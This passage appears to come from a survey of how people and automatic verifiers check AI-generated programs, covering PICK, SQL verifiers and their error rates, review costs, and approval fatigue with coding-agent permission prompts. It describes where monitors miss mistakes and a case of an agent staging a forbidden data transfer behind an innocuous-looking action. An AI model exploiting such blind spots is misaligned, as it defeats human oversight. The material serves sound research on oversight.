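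Choosing among a model's suggestions remains a problem, although Codex is long out of date and newer models need less correction. Kikot and colleagues cite a system based on a small Qwen model whose 24 candidates include a correct query for 84% of BIRD questions, but which chooses a correct one for only 65%. Better selection alone could raise accuracy by up to 19 percentage points.

### PICK: accepting and rejecting examples

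In September 2025, GPT-5 responded to a request for a regular expression that checks dates in the form dd-mm-yyyy. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that a piece of text either matches or doesn't. GPT-5's answer was

`^(0[1-9]|1[0-2])-(0[1-9]|[12][0-9]|3[01])-(\d{4})$`

The first group allows only the numbers 01 to 12, so this pattern puts the month first. It accepts 12-31-2025 and rejects 31-12-2025. A reader might miss this in the pattern but would notice it if a tool reported that 31-12-2025 was invalid.

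The example comes from Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Their tool, PICK, applies the same approach to regexes, linear temporal logic (LTL) and access policies, which are rules about who may do what. All three either accept or reject an input, so the person only has to say whether each input should be accepted. The input is text for a regex, a sequence of states for an LTL formula, and an access request for a policy. For example, a university gradebook policy must specify whether a teaching assistant who is also a student may grade a submitted assignment.

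PICK generates about four candidates and shows two examples at a time, because people notice differences more easily when they see cases side by side. It keeps score by simple rules:

- If the user accepts an example, every candidate that also accepts it gets an upvote, and every candidate that rejects it gets a downvote.
- If the user rejects an example, every candidate that accepts it gets a downvote. The others get nothing, so no candidate can win just because the user disliked the alternatives.
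- Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and a winner needs at least one upvote.
- "Unsure" changes no scores.

In an early trial, a single downvote eliminated a candidate, and many people ended up with no candidates. Requiring two downvotes made this less common. Users can also change an earlier decision, which may bring an eliminated candidate back.

In the paper's sample run, the user wants a regex for Unix file paths, and a model supplies four candidates, R1 to R4. The votes are:

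| Example | User's decision | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | accept | up | down | down | up |
| `../a/` | accept | down | up | down, out | up |
| `/a` | accept | up | down, out | down | up |
| `//` | reject | down, out | – | – | – |

After four decisions, only R4 remains. The last decision is debatable, though, since most Unix systems treat `//` as a valid path. If the user had accepted `//`, R1 would have gained an upvote and R4 a downvote. Both would have remained candidates with three upvotes and one downvote each, and PICK would have needed more examples. The user's knowledge of an obscure case can therefore decide which program is chosen.

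Unlike APEL, PICK doesn't assign probabilities or look for the mathematically best question. Prasad and colleagues limit the search to about a second because they consider people's judgements too unreliable to justify a long wait for a perfect question. Choosing a good example can still save a lot of work. Zhong and colleagues also tried APEL on regexes, with candidates from GPT-4 and a simulated user who was always right. After at most three yes-or-no answers, accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, the highest possible with those candidates. When they instead asked only about strings that the top candidate accepted, accuracy reached 68%.

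### Three studies of PICK

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with paid online participants, all of whom had programming experience. Those who worked on access policies or LTL also had to be familiar with Boolean logic. For regexes and access policies, they assigned 50 people to each of three groups. The first group read a list of four candidate programs and chose one, or said that none was right. The other two groups used PICK to classify examples, and only one of these groups could also see the programs. The shares of correct outcomes were:

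| Task | Read the programs | Examples and programs | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex: words with "b" in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Regex: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Regex: valid dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Regex: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy: firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

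PICK users scored higher than the readers on every task. Both PICK groups did significantly better on the even-position words, the dates and the accounting policy. Only one PICK group did significantly better on the 24-hour times and the gradebook. The differences on the other two tasks could be due to chance.

The dates task is the clearest example of people misjudging programs by reading them. None of its four candidates was correct, so the right response was to reject them all, but 32 of the 50 people who read the programs chose one. Readers who regularly used regexes made mistakes too, and none of the 13 got both the dates and the even-position words right.

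Seeing the programs made no significant difference to how well people did if they were already classifying examples. This weakens the case for having overseers inspect the formal output, at least with participants like these. PICK still needed the program to generate the examples.

On the policy tasks, PICK users were two to four times as likely as the readers to eliminate every candidate even though one was correct. The study counted this as a mistake, but it is often safer than approving the wrong policy, because the user knows to try again. This comparison was unplanned, so it needs a separate test.

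For LTL, 50 people with no assumed knowledge of the language classified sequences of coloured lights. The researchers compared them with trained people from two earlier studies, including the one by Greenman and colleagues on LTL misconceptions. The candidates were formulas that the trained people had written, many of them wrong. Over three tasks, the PICK users reached the correct formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for the trained groups. The difference was significant on its own in only one of the three tasks. The comparison also favours PICK, because the trained people had to write a formula, while the PICK users had a set of candidates that always included a correct one.

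These studies come closer to measuring leverage than the experiments on reading do, but none of them had a group that saw only a final answer. Prasad and colleagues also didn't report how long people took, because they couldn't tell when participants were doing something else. We therefore don't know how much extra effort it took PICK users to make more correct choices.

### When every candidate is wrong

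Like clarifying questions, examples only help people choose among the candidates a model has proposed. In APEL's human study, a correct query was among the 16 candidates for 88% of the questions, so perfect annotators would still have failed on the other 12%. APEL offers "none of the above", but it always returns its most probable query. PICK can finish with no candidates, which proved useful in the dates task.

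A mistake that all the candidates share is harder to catch. Suppose someone asks for singers under 30 and every candidate contains `age <= 30`. A singer who is exactly 30 doesn't separate the candidates, so a search for disagreement won't necessarily include one. If the candidates are all equivalent, APEL can't generate a question for the user. PICK does somewhat better because, if a single remaining candidate still needs votes, it keeps showing examples, some that the candidate accepts and some that it rejects. The user may then notice the mistake, but only if one of those examples happens to reveal it.

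The obvious remedy is a more varied set of candidates. Prasad and colleagues suggest using several models, or altering a candidate to include mistakes people are known to make. For SQL, this could mean routinely swapping `<` and `<=`, or `JOIN` and `LEFT JOIN`, and looking for a small database on which the output changes. But the user would then have to answer more questions, many of them about mistakes the model hadn't made.

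Candidates can also appear to agree when they don't. PICK avoids this by working only with languages in which software can decide whether two programs are equivalent and can generate inputs on which they differ. Regexes and LTL meet this condition, and access policies do once the software limits the number of people and resources it considers, but general SQL doesn't. In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested three older tools that stop asking questions once the remaining programs agree on a fixed set of inputs. Even when every answer was correct, the tools ended up with the wrong program in about 15% to 24% of tasks, mostly because programs that agreed on those inputs differed on others.

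### Examples that are hard to judge

A question about a small database can still be hard to answer. One of APEL's questions required people to add 170,115 and 50,456, and another to average eight nine-digit numbers. APEL estimates effort from the number of records and doesn't account for arithmetic. Prasad and colleagues left SQL out of PICK partly because query outputs are hard to judge. People have to compare the output with the tables and work out what it should have been, whereas they can judge a date like 31-12-2025 by itself.

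Annotators can't determine the right answer to some questions because the request is ambiguous. One request in APEL's study was to count Kyle's friends, but the database contained two students called Kyle. The annotators wasted time guessing what the request meant because they hadn't written it. The person who wrote it could have immediately explained what it meant.

Even the person asking may not know what the output should look like. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) reports that some users of another query tool chose among candidates by their predicted outputs, which required them to know the structure of the result they wanted.

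Barnaby and colleagues try to make the questions easier by asking about a general situation instead of particular data. Their tool, Socrates, finds a condition under which the candidate programs behave differently, groups them by behaviour, and offers each behaviour as an option. For the singers, it might ask whether someone who has never performed should be missing from the list or appear with a 0. In a study with 18 computer science students, people answered 88.5% of such questions correctly, compared with 64.1% when they had to give the output for a specific input. That comparison doesn't show that Socrates would do better than APEL, because APEL lets people choose an output instead of working it out and typing it in.

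Socrates also brings back the risk of mistranslation, which concrete examples avoid by showing the user what the program did. A language model, GPT-4o, translates Socrates's logical conditions into English, and no software checks the translation. Barnaby and colleagues consider the risk negligible because the conditions use a small, fixed vocabulary.

Judging examples can also be boring. Some of APEL's annotators said they wouldn't want to do the task again. In PICK's LTL study, the people who reached the correct formula classified a median of 8 to 16 examples, depending on the task. An engineer might be willing to do this for a robot's safety rule, but few people would do it for every question they ask a database. A language model could judge the examples instead, but Kikot and colleagues tried this and found that the model's wrong answers were the main limit on their method.

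### Why this needs a program

None of these methods would work on a model's final answers alone. If a model answers a question about concerts with "2" on one attempt and "3" on another, the user knows the answer is uncertain but can't test either number on a smaller case. The user could ask the model the same question about a tiny database, but a correct answer there would be weak evidence for the original one, because the model might reach the two in different ways. With a query, the database applies the same join and conditions to eight records as to eight million, so a mistake that appears in the small case is also in the query that would run on the full data.

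This check also works for programs that take actions. Before an assistant runs a program to cancel all of a user's meetings after 4pm, it could test the program on a made-up calendar with one meeting at 3:30, one at exactly 4:00 and one that starts at 3:30 and ends at 4:30. The user would see which meetings disappeared, without reading the code or losing a real appointment. An assistant that decided about each meeting as it went would have no program to test first.

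## Automatic verifiers that compare a query with the request

Testing a program on small examples still requires a person to judge the outputs. An automatic verifier uses software to make that judgement. It has no reference query to compare against, because nobody would need the model's query if an expert had already written one.

Alrashed and colleagues define a verifier as a function

$$V(q, s, d) \in \{0, 1\}$$

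where *q* is the request, *s* the candidate SQL and *d* the schema. The result is 1 if the verifier accepts the query and 0 if it rejects it. Some verifiers instead give a score from 1 to 5, and the system accepts any query that reaches a chosen threshold.

### Two ways to be wrong

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong queries that a verifier accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of correct queries that it rejects. Suppose a model writes 100 queries, 20 of them wrong, and a verifier sorts them like this:

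| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct queries | 66 | 14 |
| 20 wrong queries | 12 | 8 |

The verifier accepts 12 of the 20 wrong queries, a false acceptance rate of 60%, and rejects 14 of the 80 correct ones, a false rejection rate of 17.5%. Someone who acts only on accepted queries would use 12 wrong ones out of 78, or about 15%, compared with 20% without the verifier. Of the 22 rejected queries, 14 are correct.

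Neither rate means much alone. A verifier that rejects everything never accepts a wrong query, and one that rejects a random 30% of queries will catch 30% of the wrong ones. A simple way to allow for this is to subtract the share of correct queries rejected from the share of wrong queries caught:

$$\text{margin} = (1 - \text{FAR}) - \text{FRR}$$

Here FAR and FRR are the false acceptance and false rejection rates. A verifier that rejects at random has a margin of zero, and a perfect verifier has a margin of 100 points. The verifier in the table has a margin of 22.5 points.

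### Three methods and one mistake

A user might ask for every singer and the number of concerts each has given. A candidate query that uses a plain `JOIN` would leave out Cleo, a singer who has never performed. Alrashed and colleagues tested three methods that might catch this error.

In a direct critique, a language model reads the request, the schema and the SQL, and judges whether the query matches the request. Many text-to-SQL systems already include this step. The model may notice that the join drops singers without concerts, or it may see the right tables and columns and a sensible grouping, and accept the query. It seems unlikely to catch this particular mistake, since none of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested on faulty queries identified a wrong join type.

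In a round-trip critique, a model first translates the SQL back into an English question without seeing the original request. A second call then scores the similarity of the two questions from 1 to 5, and the system accepts the query if the score is 4 or 5. If the translation is "Which singers have performed, and in how many concerts each?", the second call could detect that the request asked for every singer, not only those who have performed. But the model could also write "How many concerts has each singer given?", which is a natural paraphrase of the SQL and hides the mistake.

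Synthetic execution doesn't require a model to read the SQL at all. From the request and the schema, a model invents a small database and works out what the answer should be. The database program then runs the candidate query on the invented data, and the verifier rejects the query if the results differ. For this request, the test might be:

| Invented singer | Concerts in the data | Expected answer | Query's result |
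|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Eli | 0 | 0 | no row |

The join's error shows up because the results differ for Eli, who has no concerts. If the model had invented only singers with concerts, the results would have matched and the verifier would have accepted the query.

The model can invent the data first and then answer the question, or choose an answer first and then invent data to fit it. Alrashed and colleagues expect either order to be easier for a model than writing flawless SQL. They prefer invented data because real databases are often too big for a model to read, and a random sample of real rows may contain nothing relevant to the request. They can also ask the model to include edge cases such as zeros, duplicates and missing values.

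This resembles the search for distinguishing examples in APEL and similar tools, but it is less targeted because the model has to predict possible errors without seeing the query. It may leave out the 30-year-old singer who would expose the error in `age <= 30`. Alrashed and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reliably cover such boundary cases.

### What the three methods catch

Alrashed and colleagues measured the error rates on requests from Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA. They counted the reference queries as correct, then had a leading text-to-SQL system write a second query for each request and labelled those queries by execution accuracy. A real system's mistakes make the test harder, because SQL with random errors is easy to reject. All the verifiers used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

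| The system accepts a query if | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct critique accepts | 77.5% | 6.2% | 16.3 |
| round-trip critique accepts | 65.8% | 15.8% | 18.4 |
| synthetic execution accepts | 59.5% | 16.9% | 23.6 |
| direct and round-trip both accept | 60.3% | 16.7% | 23.0 |
| direct and synthetic both accept | 46.3% | 25.0% | 28.7 |
| round-trip and synthetic both accept | 40.2% | 30.5% | 29.3 |
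| all three accept | 36.4% | 32.6% | 31.0 |
| any one accepts | 91.4% | 1.2% | 7.4 |

Direct critique, the most common method and the one that uses the least compute, accepted more than three quarters of the wrong queries. Requiring all three methods to accept a query cut that share by about half, but rejected five times as many correct queries as direct critique alone. The margin still rose, so the extra rejections caught wrong queries better than random rejections would have. Whether they are worthwhile depends on whether a rejected query goes to a person or leaves the user without an answer.

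Small changes to the instructions also affect the trade-off between false rejections and false acceptances. Adding worked examples to the round-trip prompts reduced false rejections from 15.8% to 12.7% but raised false acceptances from 65.8% to 71.5%.

The difficulty of a request does not reliably predict whether a verifier will accept a wrong query. On BIRD, synthetic execution accepted 64% of the wrong queries for simple requests and 35% of those for challenging ones. On Spider, the rate rose from 61% for easy requests to 74% for the hardest.

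### Correcting for faulty labels

These rates are calculated as if every reference query were correct, but the audit by Alrashed and colleagues found hundreds that were not. The table therefore counts a false rejection when a verifier correctly rejects a wrong reference query, and a false acceptance when it approves a correct query that disagrees with a wrong reference.

The researchers used their hand-checked samples to re-estimate both rates for synthetic execution. The false rejection rate fell from 16.9% to about 4.2% (99% confidence interval 1.8% to 8.6%), and the false acceptance rate fell from 59.5% to about 41.2% (interval 32.5% to 49.8%). The new estimates raise the margin from 24 points to about 55, a much bigger gain than any combination of methods achieved.

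The correction probably overstates the verifier's performance a little. The samples left out any wrong reference queries that synthetic execution had accepted, and these still count in its favour. The correction also counts many rejections as justified because the request was ambiguous. That seems fair if the purpose is to warn the user, but an ambiguous request doesn't mean that the SQL was wrong. The paper doesn't give corrected rates for the other methods or the combinations.

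Still, 41% of wrong queries pass. Alrashed and colleagues examined ten wrong queries that the combination of round-trip critique and synthetic execution had accepted. Some returned the wrong columns, for instance by checking lap times without displaying them. Others had filters that were too loose, such as an "or" where the request needed an "and". Users will usually notice a missing column, but the extra rows from a loose filter are harder to spot because they look like any other rows.

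The false rejections often came from faulty tests. For a question about the average height of neutral superheroes, the model's invented data recorded missing heights as −1, which distorted the average. Other tests required an ID where the query correctly returned a name.

### Time and calls

| Method | Model calls | Average time | Tokens, without worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 1 | 8 seconds | 1,288 |
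| Round-trip critique | 2 | 41 seconds | 9,839 |
| Synthetic execution | 2 | 51 seconds | 16,949 |

Running all three methods one after another would take about 100 seconds, which is less than the roughly two minutes people took for each correct repair in the experiment by Ning and colleagues. That delay is acceptable for a report that someone will read tomorrow, but tiresome for someone exploring a database with a new question every minute. The methods don't depend on each other's results, so a system could run them at the same time and finish in roughly the time the slowest one takes.

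### Evidence from the database

A verifier can also check the query against the real data. *SQLENS* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines nine warning signs from the database with five from a language model. For one of the database signs, the tool runs each condition in the query separately and looks for any that match no rows. This would catch the search for `'C1'` in a database that stores `'c1'`. Other signs include a result that is empty or full of zeros, a join between columns that the schema doesn't link, and a join with more tables than the query's columns require.

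The last of these signs would flag the query that returned 250 for the singers' total fees, because it needs only the `singer` table but also joins `performance`. It would also flag the plain `JOIN` that counts concerts, because that query takes its columns from `singer` too. The second flag would be right if the request was for every singer and wrong if it was only for those who have performed, but the sign doesn't take the request into account.

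SQLens treats each sign as a vote that may be wrong. It estimates how reliable each sign is from how often the signs agree, without needing to know which queries are correct. It then uses the weighted votes to train a classifier.

Gong and colleagues tested this on BIRD queries from four text-to-SQL systems, and compared it with simply asking a model whether each query was correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the queries and also did the judging. Converted from the paper's precision and recall figures, the error rates are:

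| System that wrote the queries | Model's own verdict: wrong accepted | Model's own verdict: correct rejected | SQLens: wrong accepted | SQLens: correct rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 90% | 4% | 51% | 24% |
| DIN-SQL | 57% | 10% | 24% | 26% |
| MAC-SQL | 92% | 3% | 55% | 17% |
| CHESS | 84% | 7% | 55% | 19% |

Claude approved nearly all the queries except those from DIN-SQL, the weakest of the four systems that generated them. SQLens caught far more of the wrong queries, though its lead over Claude was only 24 to 28 points on the three better systems. On the Spider benchmark, where fewer queries were wrong, only about a third to a half of SQLens's warnings were correct.

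The clearest warning signs also become rarer as systems improve. An abnormal result almost always meant the query was wrong, but such results exposed only 13% of the errors made by CHESS, the most accurate system, compared with 37% of DIN-SQL's.

One of the paper's examples shows that fixing a query's visible mistakes can leave a less visible one. A user asks how many of the clients who opened accounts at the Jesenik branch were women. The model's query writes "jesenik" for "Jesenik", searches for "Female" where the data have "F", and joins clients to accounts on the wrong columns. It returns 0, which looks suspicious. With the two values corrected, it would return 23, which is believable, but the join would still be wrong and the right answer is 26.

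SQLens makes about five model calls and takes under 30 seconds on average, including its attempts to repair the query. Gong and colleagues intend it for checking queries in the background rather than while a user waits.

### Training a model to name the error

*ErrorLLM* trains a 7-billion-parameter model to recognise mistakes in queries. The researchers added a special token to the model's vocabulary for each of 12 error types, such as a missing condition or an unnecessary table, and another for "no error". The trained model reads the request, the schema, the query and the result of running it, and can output only these tokens.

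Some of the training examples were correct queries that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for instance by changing "Completed" to "Complete". Others were real mistakes by models. For these, another model compared the query with the reference, labelled the error and proposed a repair. The researchers kept the label only if the repaired query gave the right result. The real mistakes improved detection much more than the artificial ones. Leaving them out of training lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 78 to 68, while leaving out the artificial ones lowered it by less than two points.

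On BIRD queries written by GPT-4o, the verifier caught 76% of the wrong queries, and 80% of its warnings were right. That works out to 24% of wrong queries accepted and 15% of correct ones rejected, so it rejected wrong queries at a rate 61 percentage points higher than correct ones. Checking only whether the queries ran would have caught 3% of the wrong ones.

This is the best published result discussed here, but the errors came from a fairly weak generator, which got only 56% of the questions right. Also, the training and test questions both came from BIRD, so the model could have learned the annotators' habits as well as what makes a query wrong. In a separate test of identifying error types, it scored zero on subquery and operator errors because its 12 types had no equivalent for either.

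*ErrorLLM* also shows that false rejections matter when a system tries to repair whatever it rejects, because language models told to fix a correct query tend to change it. A common self-correction prompt lowered the accuracy of OpenSearch-SQL, a stronger system, from 71% to 61%. Repairs guided by ErrorLLM instead raised the original accuracy by just under one point.

Other trained verifiers have done worse on databases they hadn't seen. *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) measured how often a verifier scores a random correct query above a random wrong one. This measure is called AUROC, and guessing gives 0.5. Several models trained on 6,400 labelled queries reached 0.77 to 0.80 on familiar databases but only 0.66 to 0.67 on new ones. A larger model and more varied training databases barely helped. A company that always queries the same database could still benefit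 from training its own verifier.

In *TraceSQL*, Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tried to make a trained verifier's decisions easier to inspect. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 answer a fixed list of questions about the request and the query, such as whether the grouping matches, and a small statistical model turns 67 such features into a verdict. An overseer can see which features led to a rejection. On 1,521 queries for new databases, the verdict was right 62.5% of the time, only slightly more often than the 57% that accepting every query would have achieved. The verifier accepted 41% of the wrong queries and rejected 35% of the correct ones.

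### Do different methods miss the same mistakes?

Combining verifiers works best if they fail on different queries. If two verifiers accept wrong queries at rates *p* and *p′* and their errors are independent, both will accept a wrong query with probability *pp′*. If they always fail on the same queries, the second verifier catches no wrong queries that the first misses.

Alrashed and colleagues examined whether verifiers' errors are independent for one pair, round-trip critique and synthetic execution, and only for false rejections. If the errors were independent, at least one of the two methods would reject 30.0% of correct queries, and both would reject 2.7%. The measured rate for at least one was 30.5%. For both, they report a rate mostly below 1% in their discussion and conclude that the methods complement each other, but their results table gives 4.0%, which suggests that the errors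 overlap slightly more than independent errors would.

False acceptances matter more to an overseer, and the published rates allow a rough check. The results include the share of wrong queries that both methods accept. It also equals the sum of the two methods' false acceptance rates minus the rate at which at least one method accepts a wrong query.

| Pair | If independent | Reported | Calculated from "at least one accepts" |
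|---|---|---|---|
| Direct and round-trip | 51.0% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Direct and synthetic | 46.1% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| Round-trip and synthetic | 39.2% | 40.2% | 41.2% |

The last two columns should be identical, but they differ by up to six points. This may be because the rates come from different runs, so small gaps between rates aren't meaningful. Both columns still suggest that direct and round-trip critique tend to miss the same mistakes, while round-trip critique and synthetic execution mostly miss different ones. This is likely because a model has to read the SQL in both kinds of critique, whereas the database runs it in synthetic execution. With synthetic execution, a model that wrongly believes `JOIN` keeps every singer will still get a result without Eli.

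### Does the verifier share the generator's mistakes?

None of this shows whether a verifier tends to miss the mistakes its own model would make. Suppose the generator reads "every singer" as "every singer who has performed". If the verifier reads it the same way, it will expect an answer without Eli and accept the faulty query.

Alrashed and colleagues argue that a fresh instance of a model is independent enough to verify a query if it can't see the generator's reasoning, because a model tends to justify a query it has just generated. They also argue for hiding the request during back-translation, because an independent translation is unlikely to undo the original error by accident. The argument is plausible, but they used the same model for every verifier and didn't compare fresh instances with ones that had seen the generator's reasoning.

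Richardson's experiments come closer to a test. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each of 800 BIRD questions, and Richardson took the most frequent one, which was right 45% of the time. The methods for predicting which of these queries were correct scored as follows:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| How many of the eight queries were identical | 0.68 |
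| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.82 |

Eight attempts by one model are not independent. GPT-4o-mini often made the same mistake in all eight, especially on simpler queries, so the agreement looked like confidence. Judging in a fresh call worked somewhat better, even with the same model. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed a query, revised it and rated the result all at once, it rated its confidence at 90% or higher for 99% of its answers, and fewer than half were correct. This supports separating the judge from the writer, though the two tests also differed in how they asked for the rating.

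Changing the provider made little difference for a single judge. Claude did barely better than GPT-4o, which comes from the same company as the generator. The judge's strength seems to have mattered more. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.72 to 0.68 when it judged queries written by the stronger GPT-4.1-mini.

Combining GPT-4o with Claude gave a clear gain. Richardson attributes it to the two judges making different errors, and notes that their scores had a correlation of only 0.43. The correlation doesn't directly measure shared errors, because two good judges will agree to some extent by both being right. Richardson also didn't report results for a pair of judges from the same provider, so part of the gain could come from adding any second judge.

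Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in all these experiments. Current verifiers would probably catch more of the same mistakes, but current generators also make fewer of the mistakes that are easy to catch. Richardson's result with GPT-4.1-mini suggests that a verifier has to improve along with the generator just to stay as useful.

### Misconceptions and unstated intents

Prasad and colleagues, who built PICK, want a person to judge the examples because the person's request may be unclear and the language model may have misconceptions. Misconceptions are a particular problem for round-trip critique. In linear temporal logic, Red U Green requires green to come on eventually, but about half of the students Greenman and colleagues tested seemed to think it doesn't. Suppose someone asks for red to stay on unless green comes on, and a model with the same misconception writes Red U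 Green. A fresh instance of that model would translate the formula back as "red stays on unless green comes on". This matches the request exactly, so the verifier would accept the wrong formula.

Synthetic execution could catch this error. If the model invented a sequence in which red stays on forever, it would predict that the formula holds. The software would report that it doesn't, because it applies the actual rules of the language regardless of how the model interprets them.

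The test does not offer this protection when the model has misunderstood the request or when the request leaves something out. If two singers are tied for youngest, a model asked for the youngest singer may give one name or both as the expected answer. Repeating the test could at least reveal the problem if the expected answer changes between runs. Alrashed and colleagues suggest using such conflicts to help the user rephrase the question.

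A false or missing fact about the data is even harder to detect. BIRD's schema description labelled the column that marks school districts "unuseful". A verifier that relied on this description would probably invent a table containing only schools, find that the query counts them correctly, and accept the query. Switching to another company's model would not help much, because that model would receive the same description.

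## What human review costs at scale

Even the strictest combination of verifiers accepts more than a third of wrong queries, and it also rejects many correct ones. Someone therefore has to review the rejected queries, and a company with thousands of queries a day has to decide how much review it can afford.

### A cost model

Suppose a model writes *N* queries a day and a share *e* of them are wrong. A verifier accepts a share *a* of the wrong queries and rejects a share *r* of the correct ones. If people review everything it rejects, the number of queries they see is

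$$F = N\left[e(1-a) + (1-e)r\right]$$

At *t* seconds per query, the review takes *Ft* seconds. If the reviewers repair a share *c* of the wrong queries they see, the number of wrong answers left is

$$R = \underbrace{Nea}_{\text{never flagged}} + \underbrace{Ne(1-a)(1-c)}_{\text{seen but not repaired}}$$

In this illustration, there are 10,000 queries a day, and 15% of them are wrong. In the experiment by Ning and colleagues, people repaired 56% of wrong queries, and each correct repair took an average of 116.7 seconds. The verifier combines round-trip critique and synthetic execution, which together accepted 40.2% of wrong queries and rejected 30.5% of correct ones.

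| | Queries reviewed | Review time per day | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 1,500 |
| People review every query | 10,000 | 324 hours | 660 |
| People review what the verifier rejects | 3,490 | 113 hours | 998 |

Reviewing every answer would take about 40 people working eight hours a day. Reviewing only the answers the verifier flags would take 14 people, but about 340 more wrong answers would get through, for a total of 998. The verifier never flagged 603 of these, and reviewers saw the other 395 but didn't fix them.

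These figures come from different studies, so they show only how the parts of the workload fit together. Every query in the repair experiment was wrong, and nobody measured how long people take to approve a correct one. About 2,590 of the 3,490 rejected queries are correct, and if people could approve each of those in 30 seconds, the daily total would fall from 113 hours to 51. The calculation also assumes that reviewers never turn a correct query into a wrong one.

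Faulty benchmark labels also inflate the verifier's error rates. With Alrashed and colleagues' corrected rates for synthetic execution alone, people would review about 1,240 queries in 40 hours and leave roughly as many wrong answers as with the uncorrected rates. Most of the difference in review time comes from false rejections.

False rejections matter even more as the model improves. With the original verifier and everything else unchanged, the results for lower error rates are:

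| Share of queries that are wrong | Review time per day | Share of reviewed queries that are wrong | Wrong answers left | Review time per repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 113 hours | 26% | 998 | 14 minutes |
| 5% | 104 hours | 9% | 333 | 37 minutes |
| 1% | 100 hours | 2% | 67 | 3 hours |

The number of wrong queries falls by a factor of 15, but review time falls by only 12% because the verifier still rejects nearly a third of the correct queries.

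Human judgement in the APEL study cost about $1.25 to $2.10 for each of the 240 questions. Each student received $15 for a batch of 30 questions, plus $5 or $10 for accurate work, so the 20 completed batches cost between $300 and $500. At that rate, 10,000 questions a day would cost roughly $12,500 to $21,000 daily. These figures exclude the time the researchers spent building the tool.

### Fewer mistakes and less attention

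The second table uses a repair rate of 56% no matter how rare mistakes become. In practice the rate would probably fall, because people miss a larger share of mistakes when there are few to find.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students had practised with feedback and knew what share of the images showed cancer. When that share was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. When the share was higher, they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms.

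Adding reviewers didn't solve the problem. If each reviewer independently catches a mistake with probability *p*, a majority of three catches it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

This is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. In the 10% condition, the majority verdict of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a typical student did. A company could instead act on any single reviewer's objection, but it would have to handle more false alarms.

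Experts can also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes a study that slipped extra cases into a breast-screening practice's ordinary work, where about 1% of cases then showed cancer. The radiologists missed more cancers there than in a test set where cancer was common.

A reviewer of generated SQL also sees a machine's suggestion, which may make the effect stronger. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a mock model drew boxes around letters it had supposedly identified as targets. As the model became more accurate, people did better overall but became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter.

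None of these experiments used queries, and a reviewer who can compare SQL with a request has more information than someone looking at a cell. Still, a verifier that rejects few correct queries should help keep reviewers alert. When 1% of all queries are wrong, about one in 50 of those the original verifier sends to reviewers is wrong, compared with about one in eight under the corrected rates for synthetic execution.

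A falling error rate can therefore make review less effective without making the answers worse. In the illustration, if 1% of queries were wrong and reviewers repaired none of them, 100 wrong answers would remain, compared with 333 at a 5% error rate with working review. But the company would be paying for 100 hours of review a day with no benefit.

### Approving by habit

The same problem arises when an AI agent asks for permission to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, and warns that manual review "can become habitual". Most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

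A test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the website Hyrax, testers for Anthropic blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it used the results to justify approving most actions automatically. Still, one would expect the decline within a session if people were approving commands without reading them.

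Some users stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. All 290 reports involve damage, so they can't show how often approval fails.

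Better prompts help, at a price. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve an agent's actions. In one scenario, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which looks fine, but several steps earlier it copied raw invoice rows into that file. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

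| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The description and the exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| All of that, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

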